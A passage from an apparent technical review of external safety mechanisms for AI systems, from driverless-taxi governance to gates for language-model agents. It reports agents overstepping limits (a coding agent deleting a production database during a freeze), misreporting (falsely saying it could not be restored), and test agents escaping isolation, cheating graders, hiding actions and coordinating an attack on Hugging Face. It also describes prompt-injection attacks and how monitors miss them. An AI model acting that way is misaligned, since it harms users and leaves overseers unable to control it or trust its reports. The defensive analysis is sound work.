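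Conditional safety certificates provide evidence for such levels. Each certificate lists what a component guarantees under several sets of conditions, so that software can look up the guarantee that currently applies. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses contracts of this form for machine-learning components. It divides the ODD into situations, each with its own estimate of whether the component is safe. For example, combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations.

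Separate estimates matter because an average can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in heavy rain, and that 5 per cent of encounters happen in heavy rain. The overall rate is

0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴

or about 1 in 1,700. A detector that has to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 passes on average, but in heavy rain it misses ten times too many. If the governance function knows this, it can allow the detector in clear weather and keep the shuttle in the depot when it pours.

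Herd and colleagues also record the uncertainty that comes from having little evidence. With n observations of safe or unsafe behaviour in a situation, this uncertainty is usually 2/(n + 2), or 20 per cent after eight observations and 0.2 per cent after 998. An operator could withhold authority until the uncertainty for a situation falls below a chosen limit. When Herd and colleagues applied the method to an object detector trained on a large collection of driving images, it revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid. They have not yet combined the contracts of several components, and turning the estimates into authority levels would be a further step.

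The ODD has also spread to computer security. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a Security ODD for AI agents that defend an organisation's network. It is a set of permitted combinations of four things:

Security ODD ⊆ assets × time windows × data sensitivity × responses

In their example, the agent may isolate a test machine during normal supervised operation, but isolating a customer-facing service requires two people's approval. It may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation. Three of the four control states give the agent increasing authority: to only recommend actions, to take reversible ones, and to take high-impact ones that people have authorised in advance. The fourth halts the agent. If the record of planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent falls back to recommending. If a rehearsal shows that staff cannot undo its actions in time, it loses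 the authority to take them until a new test succeeds.

One of Kang and colleagues' scenarios shows what a separate governance function adds to a monitor. An agent detects that thousands of files on an important server are being renamed, concludes that the cause is ransomware, and disconnects the server. But the renaming is part of an approved migration, and customers lose their service. Nothing on the server shows that the migration is approved, so checking only the files would have supported the agent's conclusion. Checking the schedule of planned changes would have shown that it was wrong. Kang and colleagues worked through two such scenarios on paper and have no measurements from an operating security centre.

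Some researchers would include social expectations among the conditions. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, describe domains that specify which values take priority in a given context and when the vehicle must hand over control. One example is a vehicle that passes cyclists at a legal distance but still frightens them. The proposal is conceptual, and writing such expectations as rules looks much harder than measuring physical conditions such as fog.

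### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case of a missing or late governance decision involves a fleet of driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo was operating about 1,000 robotaxis there (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

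In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left vehicles waiting in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

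A Waymo director told city supervisors that the vehicles handled the early stages of the blackout without many problems, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The remote workers became overloaded as the outage continued into the evening. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its vehicles to pull over, and brought them back to the depots in waves. Service resumed the next afternoon.

By then, at least three of the vehicles had directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and vehicles blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and people had to retrieve more than 60 vehicles by hand. SFCTA and KQED both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.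 That is more than the whole city fleet in the Axios report, so the figure probably counts stops rather than vehicles.

Vehicles that each act cautiously can together overwhelm the remote workers who help them. Suppose 20 workers each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute. If a blackout raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. These numbers are invented, but KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo employed 70 remote workers for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Each request is sensible given the information available to the vehicle, which does not include how many others are asking for help. A monitor that checks for collisions would not flag a stationary car.

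Several decisions that day needed information from outside any one vehicle. When to stop accepting passengers depended on the length of the queue, and keeping cars away from the substation depended on where the fire engines were going. Even crossing without confirmation depended partly on knowing that the whole district had lost power, since a single dark signal might have some other cause. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that this was an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began having trouble.

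A supporter of better components could argue that a car able to cross every dark signal unaided would never have joined the queue, and Waymo's remedy goes partly in that direction. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that vehicles can cross dark intersections without asking for confirmation. But this is also a governance decision, because a central function uses outside information to give every vehicle more authority. Raising that authority requires evidence. If all 7,000 crossings were safe, as Waymo has told the city, the usual calculation gives 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate below about 1 in 2,300. However, some of those vehicles had human confirmation, so the figure does not apply directly to vehicles that cross alone.

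The outage shows that someone has to make such decisions for a fleet, but not that the function must be automatic, since Waymo's managers eventually suspended the service. They could have done it earlier with a written rule, such as stopping new trips when the expected wait for a remote worker exceeds two minutes.

A rule can also draw on events publicly known in advance. KQED (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymo vehicles became stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. The date and place were public, but staff would still have had to foresee the problem.

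### Flooded roads

Flooding led to more suspensions in spring 2026. On 20 April, a driverless Waymo vehicle entered a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might not stop for flooded lanes, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It had no finished remedy at the time, so as a stopgap it issued an update that restricted operation in areas and at times with a heightened risk of flooding on faster roads (Quartz, 2026). The update kept the vehicles away from places where their weakness in recognising water was most dangerous, but did not fix that weakness.

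On 20 May, an empty Waymo vehicle drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo used National Weather Service alerts to prepare for bad weather, but told reporters that rain fell so heavily and quickly that the vehicle was stuck before any alert went out, according to Carscoops. By the next day, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, with San Antonio already paused. A few days later, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the total at six cities.

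These suspensions show a governance function in real use and its main weakness, which is that it can act only on the information it receives. A street may flood before a county-wide weather service issues a warning, so the function also needs faster sources, such as rain gauges or reports from vehicles that have just met standing water. Each vehicle still needs its own way to detect a flood, because the first to arrive may have no vehicle ahead of it to report the water.

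### When the function is needed

One reason to have a separate governance function is that the monitor may rely on assumptions that hold only under conditions it cannot sense. Engineers can look for such assumptions by checking where each value in the monitor's formula comes from. For example, the shuttle measures its speed but uses a preset constant for its deceleration.

The designers could avoid the problem by always assuming ice. With 15.5 metres of free road, the shuttle would then be limited to about 6.4 metres per second instead of 10, even on a dry summer day. The function is worth having if the operator cares about losing that third of the speed. If always assuming the worst case would reduce performance only slightly, the designers should do that and leave the function out.

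Sometimes safety requires action long before the monitor can detect a problem. Suppose a drone that flies at 15 metres per second is 10 kilometres from home with 20 minutes of battery left. In still air it gets back in 11 minutes. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second it needs 33 minutes, so its battery will run out before it gets home. A monitor that predicts only a few seconds ahead would detect no danger until the battery was nearly empty. The safe decision was to turn back earlier or not to take off, and making that decision depended on the wind forecast.

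Many units can also create a risk together even when each behaves acceptably, as in San Francisco. A hundred delivery robots could similarly block a hospital entrance if they all chose the same quiet pavement outside it. A monitor on each robot can keep it from hitting anyone, but keeping the entrance clear requires a limit on how many robots may be there at once.

Finally, permission may depend on facts that no sensor on the system could detect. A road may be empty because the police have closed it for a parade, or the activity a security agent observes may be an approved migration. In both cases, the system's action is physically possible and appears harmless based on its sensor data, and only a schedule or an official notice shows otherwise.

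Where none of these reasons applies, a governance function adds little. A sorting machine in a heated warehouse works under nearly constant conditions, so a monitor with fixed limits can cover them. A governance function is also unnecessary where the worst action does little harm. A pavement robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second stops in 1.2 metres even if it brakes as weakly as the shuttle does on ice, so tracking the weather would hardly make it safer. In such cases, the function would introduce another source of faults and needless stoppages.

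### Could the monitor do the same job?

Mathematically, engineers can merge governance into the safety envelope by including the road surface and visibility in the system's state. A monitor that treated unseen road as occupied and received a reliable figure for grip would by itself slow the shuttle to 8.2 metres per second in icy fog. This may well be the better design for a single vehicle with one or two changing conditions, because it has fewer parts.

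The argument for a separate governance function is that the monitor has to stay simple. The monitor's value in the safety case depends on q, the probability that it has a flaw. If adding weather feeds, maps, event calendars and staffing data to the monitor raised q from 1 to 5 per cent, the p·q bound would rise from 1 failure in 100,000 demands to 1 in 20,000. The rules about parades and staffing also change every few weeks, and if they were part of the monitor, each change would require revisiting its assurance. Fleet-wide decisions have to be made outside the individual vehicle anyway.

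Separation helps only if the connection between the two functions is narrow. The shuttle's monitor could accept only messages that give one of the four levels in the table. If no valid message arrived for ten seconds, it would assume ice. A fault in the weather software could then produce the wrong level, but not a braking figure that engineers had never tested.

### The function needs assurance too

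A governance function that permits too much defeats the monitor below it. Suppose it wrongly allows dry-road driving on an icy road on 1 demand in 1,000. On those demands the monitor brakes too late, and the network, which learned mostly from dry roads, fails to stop in time on 1 in 10. This adds

10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴

to the shuttle's chance of failure, ten times the bound of 10⁻⁵ that the monitor was supposed to provide. To keep the addition down to 10⁻⁵, the function may make this error on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Multiplying the network's ordinary failure rate by the function's error rate would miss this, because ice makes both more likely.

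The function therefore needs about as much assurance as the monitor that relies on it. This need not lead to an endless series of functions that check one another, because a short table is easy to inspect and engineers can test it against past weather records. If the table's lowest level is safe in all conditions, engineers can also design the function so that data errors move it towards that level.

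Excessive restriction can also cause harm. Suspending the shuttle strands passengers, and some of them may drive home on the same ice. The safety case should cover the risk of wrongly stopping the service as well as wrongly allowing it to run, and the function should stop a fleet gradually, at places the operator has chosen in advance.

### Must it be independent of the AI's provider?

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that governance by an AI's provider is not governance, comparing it to a football team refereeing its own match. In his view, judgement requires authority independent of the party being judged, but current arrangements, including outside regulation, depend on the provider's cooperation. He proposes a judgement layer that connects to the AI system while it runs but is structurally separate from it, and whose decisions can be inspected. The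 proposal is conceptual and untested.

His argument is persuasive when a provider benefits from a decision that harms others. During a blackout, a taxi company that keeps operating continues to earn fares but delays ambulances and other drivers. Outsiders also find it hard to check such decisions afterwards. SFCTA reports that at the March 2026 hearing, Waymo declined to tell supervisors how long its disabled vehicles had blocked traffic. The city's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices into its software, but its representative would not commit to that at the hearing.

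The argument is much weaker when the hazard is ice. The operator and the public both want the shuttle to stay on the road, and the company that built it knows most about its brakes. An outside body would need the same data and might receive it later. Sawaf's standard also rejects a framework entirely if it fails anywhere between small harms and autonomous misconduct. Safety engineers do not normally reason this way. A speed limit for icy roads is worth having even if it would not help against an AI trying to escape control.

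A provider can use separate hardware and restricted access to keep the AI component from changing its own authority level. Organisational independence matters most for decisions in which the provider's interests differ from the public's.

California divides responsibility for emergency restrictions on autonomous vehicles between local officials and manufacturers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that local emergency officials may declare temporary zones that the vehicles must not enter. Manufacturers have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The official sets how long the restriction lasts and may extend it, according to California DMV's reasons for the rules.

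The company thus keeps the everyday decisions about weather and faults, while a public official can reduce the fleet's authority without the company's agreement. The official cannot order a vehicle onto a road that the company considers unsafe, which limits the damage from a mistaken or forged order. An attacker who could send false orders might still empty a district of vehicles or force a whole fleet to look for parking.

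## Does the same reasoning hold for language-model agents?

An agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it search files, send messages, spend money or run programs. Suppose the shuttle company uses one to answer passengers' email, with tools to read messages, look up bookings, issue refunds and send replies. The language model is the AI component, and it will sometimes choose a wrong action, as the driving network does. Engineers can put an external mechanism between the model and its tools, but this mechanism will differ from an emergency brake in several ways.

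### What carries over from vehicles and aircraft

The model cannot act directly. It produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into tool calls, such as a request to refund 40 euros on a particular booking. A gate at this point is simpler than the shuttle's brake in one respect, because the call contains the exact amount, which doesn't have to be estimated from a camera image. The gate also usually has more time, since a refund can wait an hour for a member of staff, while a brake has to respond within a fraction of a second.

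The safety envelope is harder to define for a language-model agent. The shuttle's envelope follows from its speed and brakes, but no equation gives the largest safe refund, so someone has to write the limits. Even within those limits, two refunds can look alike when one is correct and the other is based on a passenger's lie.

An agent may also have no safe state to fall back to. Refusing a single refund does little harm, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a booking may have cancelled the old seat without reserving the new one. Stopping also does not undo what has already happened. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to reverse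 this, but it could not. Engineers who work on agents therefore rely heavily on backups, test copies and delays before an action becomes final.

Finally, people may try to make the agent fail. The bound p·q, the network's failure rate multiplied by the probability that its monitor has a flaw, relies on demands arriving at random. An attacker who finds a message that always fools the agent raises p to 1 for the demands they create, and the bound becomes q alone. With the earlier figures, it weakens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, so nearly all the confidence against an attacker has to come from the gate.

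### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a design for such a gate since 1972, when a study for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor. It controls what users and programs may do to files, devices and other resources, and it needs four properties:

- **Non-bypassable:** no other route leads to the resource. If the email agent also holds the password to the payment system, it can go round the gate.
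- **Evaluable:** the gate is simple enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.
- **Always invoked:** it checks every operation, not just the first in a session or those that look risky.
- **Tamper-proof:** nothing the agent does can change the gate's code, rules or records.

These properties detail the two conditions for an external mechanism. An evaluable gate is one that engineers can assure without trusting the model, and the other three properties ensure that the model cannot alter or bypass the gate.

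Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate of this kind for AI agents. In the shuttle company's case, a refund would pass through it as follows:

1. The agent proposes to refund 40 euros on booking 1182.
2. The gate converts the request to a standard form, so that two requests that differ only in the order of their fields get the same verdict.
3. It compares the request with the current rules and the current state, such as whether the passenger paid and whether the company has already refunded the booking.
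4. It permits the refund, denies it or defers it to a person. If a rule is missing or the gate breaks down, the refund does not go ahead.
5. It records the request, the version of the rules, a digital fingerprint of the state, and the decision. Each record also contains the fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable.
6. If the verdict is positive, the gate issues a signed permit for this exact request. The payment service rejects any request without a valid permit.

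The permit is valid only for the rules and state that the gate used. If another employee refunds the booking in the meantime, the permit no longer matches the current state, and the payment service rejects it.

In Fatmi's tests, half of the decisions took no more than 2.2 milliseconds and 95 per cent took less than 10. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. By another measure, however, about 7 in 10,000 attempts were executions without a valid permit, even in normal operation. Fatmi attributes these to malformed requests and to faults that the test software introduced on purpose. He works for the company that develops the gate, and someone independent should check this, because the design's value depends on there being no such executions.

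A permitted type of action can still be wrong at a particular time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a refund that is within the agent's limit but needs a manager's approval or falls in a period when the company has suspended refunds. The paper proposes a gate that checks each action against three sets of rules and applies the strictest result. The rules cover what the agent may access, what its owner wants, and what the receiving site declares about the action, such as whether it is reversible. The gate combines a monitor with a governance function like the Security ODD.

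### Keeping instructions apart from data

Even a perfect gate may permit a call the user never wanted. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A passenger's message might include an instruction to send the day's booking list to an outside address. If the agent is allowed to look up bookings and send replies, both calls may look normal.

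CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, keeps the user's instructions separate from everything else the system reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. Suppose an employee asks the system to refund the passenger who wrote this morning about a cancelled trip.

A privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the booking number and refunds that booking. It never sees the email. A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the number, but it has no tools. Conventional software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy written by people and allows or denies the call.

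The privileged model wrote the program without reading the email, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program. It can still change the booking number that the quarantined model extracts, so the policies have to deal with false values. A policy might, for example, allow refunds only to the card that paid for the booking.

Researchers mostly test such defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and a set of injection attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of these attacks while completing about as many tasks as before. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67 per cent. In a later run for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's code and were comparing it with their own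 design, which completed 59, so a better-tuned version of CaMeL might do better. The security result is consistent across these tests, but the share of tasks completed varies widely.

The loss of usefulness is greatest when an agent has to revise its plan after reading something, such as a shop's page that requires it to log in before paying. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, and introduced a test of 60 tasks that all do. On this test, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks, whichever model it used. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 53 per cent without any defence. CaMeL's guarantee comes from fixing the plan before the system reads outside material, so it cannot easily handle a task whose next step depends on that material.

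More capable models write better plans in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One of the researchers also worked on CaMeL.

Their main finding concerns systems of several agents. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It got the data from a database agent, correctly treated it as untrusted, and then copied it into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted those instructions, including a command the researchers had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. All three agents were running CaMeL and each worked as specified, but the combination was unsafe, as with the shuttle's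 doors.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data between agents through a separate channel and having the software reject any instruction that contains that data. They ran 949 attack cases on each of the five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the new channel.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, so a rule such as "close every incident ticket before finishing" is hard to write. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the privileged model's program before it runs. They convert it into a finite set of states, much as designers do for a shield, and a tool called a model checker examines every path. If a path isolates a computer without the required approval, the checker returns that path and the privileged model rewrites the program. The checker approximates loops,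 so it may reject some safe programs.

### Covering every effect

A gate is useful only if every consequential action goes through it. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) generalizes this argument by drawing one boundary around all the effects a system can produce and another around all the effects its rules cover. The rules work where the boundaries overlap. Effects outside the rules are a risk, and rules about effects the system cannot produce are "theater". In McCann's example, a filter checks an agent's outgoing email for sensitive data, but the agent can also send data out through its web browser, which nobody checks.

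McCann argues that adding more filters will not reliably make the boundaries match, partly because of Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no checker that reads the code an agent writes can always predict correctly whether that code would break a rule.

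His alternative is to stop the agent's code from producing effects itself. The code can only describe a requested effect, such as "refund booking 1182", which a single gate then performs or refuses. The gate only has to determine whether this particular request has permission, which a computer can always do, rather than predict what a program will do. Since the gate is the only way to produce an effect, the two boundaries coincide.

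McCann also calculates what happens if a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways to produce an effect. After 100 actions, the chance that at least one escaped it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The calculation treats each action as an independent 1 per cent risk. But an agent that never uses the unmonitored tool poses no such risk, while one that is trying to evade its controls may find that tool first. The calculation is a good reason to worry about gaps in monitoring, but it does not estimate how often agents will use them.

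McCann, who works for a software company, cautions that a system can enforce a policy perfectly even when the policy is wrong. He limits his claim to actions and leaves the content of a model's answers to other methods. Most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding to meet his standard.

The choice of tools matters as much as the gate. If one permitted effect is "run this program", every program passes through the gate, but Rice's theorem again limits the gate's ability to judge whether a program is safe. Sending every effect through the gate is much more valuable when each tool does one narrow thing. A gate can check a request to refund one booking far more easily than a request to run any command on the booking database.

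### Telling an agent about a code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

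The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. The agent could still run commands on the database, so only the model's compliance could have prevented the deletion. Engineers could have enforced the freeze whether or not the model complied, by storing it as a setting the agent couldn't alter and having the database reject changes while it was on.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in agents in the ControlBench tests, which often treated a restriction or stop signal as a preference expressed in the conversation. Publicly available safety add-ons reduced the failure rate only from 63 to 58 per cent, and a system that selected the agent's skills automatically reduced it to 59. Those tasks were adversarial, but the incident involving Lemkin's database shows that the same kind of failure can happen without an attacker.

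Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also announced a mode that lets the agent plan and discuss but not change code, and promised easier restoration from backups. The separation is the most important change because it protects live data even when nobody has declared a freeze. Someone still has to move finished changes to the live system, and that step needs its own safeguard. The false claim about the backup also suggests that users should get information about backups from the backup system rather than from the agent that caused the damage.

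### The Hugging Face incident

A year later, agents got past controls that engineers had built to contain them. OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased research model, on cybersecurity challenges in an environment that was meant to be isolated. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lu and Bengio report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

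The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the first warning signs in May and the last week before OpenAI intervened.

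Lu and Bengio sort the failures by whether they lay mainly in the model or in the system around it. In general terms, these were the main ones:

| Place | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Models | Agents sought answers by unauthorised means, kept going when tasks looked impossible, and concealed some of their actions |
| Models and system | Agents set up shared communication that nobody had authorised, using a service that all of them could reach |
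| Isolation | A service with limited internet access gave the agents a route to the wider internet |
| Permissions | Agents gained more access than OpenAI had granted them |
| Monitoring | Staff saw some of this behaviour in May but did not recognise the wider risk, and tests continued until an alert on 19 July |

The models' persistence played a large part in the incident. Of the 898 challenges, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the challenges that the agents discussed during the incident. Many agents had already obtained an answer by cheating but expected the automatic grader to reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find out how the grader worked. The grader had no check that would have rejected those answers. Some agents refused to take part and described the activity as unethical. Another hesitated to attack a real company but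 continued after a different agent sent it a "GO" message.

The surrounding system lacked the protections OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI later found that its production software and standing instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. It claims that its current monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim about its production guardrails. OpenAI made these assessments itself, when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

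The incident is strong evidence that external mechanisms can fail against a capable component. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. A shuttle's driving network does not search for weaknesses in its emergency brake. An agent may do so, and many agents can share what they find. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a usable flaw, the chance that at least one would find it is

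1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70 per cent

Every agent that receives its message can then use the flaw, so a weakness that a single agent would almost never find can defeat the isolation for the whole group.

However, the isolation that the agents defeated depended on a large, general-purpose software service, not a small gate that engineers had analysed completely. It is hard to argue that something so complicated has no flaws. This makes the requirement that a reference monitor be evaluable more important, and it means that engineers have to count every service the agent can reach as part of the boundary.

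DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to the common description of the agents as rogue. They were still pursuing the assigned task after the containment failed, so he asks how a test gave them real power over other people's systems. He considers a better-behaved model only part of the answer. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report. Both views are compatible with the evidence. Models that stopped when a task looked impossible would have had little reason to attack anyone, and better isolation would have contained models that did not stop.

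### Harms that simple rules cannot judge

Supporters of built-in safety have a stronger case for language-model agents than for vehicles, because many harms depend on what an action means. DeBardeleben describes an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic check. Both are permitted changes to a settings file, but either may hide that the results are wrong. A gate could require approval for changes to diagnostics, but nobody can list every edit that would mislead a scientist.

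Tracking the source of data doesn't solve this either. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. If an attacker has written part of the file, a design such as CaMeL cannot separate good instructions from bad ones, because the user has told it to obey both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independently developed defences all had trouble with the same few cases of this kind, and attributes this to a limit of the whole approach rather than a weakness of any one design.

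Developers can use a filter, a smaller model that classifies text as harmful or not. On *AgentDyn*, the ProtectAI filter reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 38 per cent to under 1 per cent. But it also reduced the task completion rate from 53 per cent to zero, because it misclassified helpful instructions as malicious. Another filter, PromptGuard2, left ordinary tasks unaffected but let 27 per cent of attacks succeed. A theoretical result from 2025 shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects cannot catch every harmful prompt.

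Training has meanwhile become more effective. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any external defence. On AgentDyn, a version of Llama that Meta had trained to resist injections completed 55 per cent of ordinary tasks, while 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Its testers considered this a better balance than the external defences offered, but 9 per cent is far too high for an agent that can move money. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's perfect score as proof of general immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model in a large trial.

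External rules are therefore strongest where a harm depends on which tool an agent uses, how much it spends or where it sends data. Preventing false statements or misleading edits depends more on the model's own judgement. The shuttle company can use a gate to guarantee that no refund exceeds 50 euros, but it needs evidence about the model to claim that passengers rarely receive wrong advice.

### How developers combine the two

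OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident includes both safeguards outside the model and changes to its training. It is building stricter isolation for its test environments, intended to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. DeBardeleben notes that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from a few days of the intrusion, far more than people could have approved one by one.

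Human approval is more useful when developers reserve it for the few actions that need it, because people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading. Tallam and Miller propose that an agent could read ordinary information after a basic check but would need a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files based on untrusted data. Irreversible or external actions, such as payments, would need full checks and stronger approval. DeBardeleben adds that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it, and that controls should be stricter for actions that are harder to undo.

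OpenAI now also requires a monitor to read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitor can detect a plan to deceive someone, which a simple gate would miss. However, it is only partly independent of the model, because it is an AI that may share the model's errors and it relies on text the model produces.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Such a case depends heavily on how independent the three are. If training fails and a model learns to hide its intentions, it may write misleading reasoning, which would also weaken the monitor. Containment can still hold if engineers designed it to withstand attacks by the model and can support that claim with evidence other than the model's good behaviour in tests.

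## What do safety standards and regulators require?

A safety standard is a document in which engineers, companies and regulators agree on how to build a system that is safe and how to show that it is. Most standards are not law, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has done enough. HSE, Britain's regulator for workplace safety, treats IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, as its benchmark of good practice. Some documents require a mechanism outside the AI component under stated conditions, some make approval easier for a designer who has one, and others let the designer settle the question in the safety case.

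### Control and protection in chemical plants

The clearest rules are those for chemical plants and refineries, where engineers keep protection separate from control. A basic process control system holds temperatures, pressures and flows in their normal ranges. A safety instrumented system shuts the process down if it detects dangerous conditions, for example by closing a fuel valve. If an AI ran the plant, it would replace the control system, and the safety instrumented system would be the mechanism outside the AI.

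The standard for this industry is IEC 61511. IEC (2003) published the first edition, and the set of documents on sale from IEC (2026) contains the second, from 2016 with an amendment of 2017. Both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function runs continuously |
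|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand. A SIL applies to a whole function, including its sensor, logic and valve. Designers can combine functions, for example using a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system to meet a SIL 3 need. If a single function seems to need SIL 4, designers should consider changing the process or adding layers of protection, according to the 2003 edition, because such high performance is hard to achieve and maintain. The edition also notes that engineers can assess many design errors only qualitatively, so for software the failure probability is more a target than a measurement.

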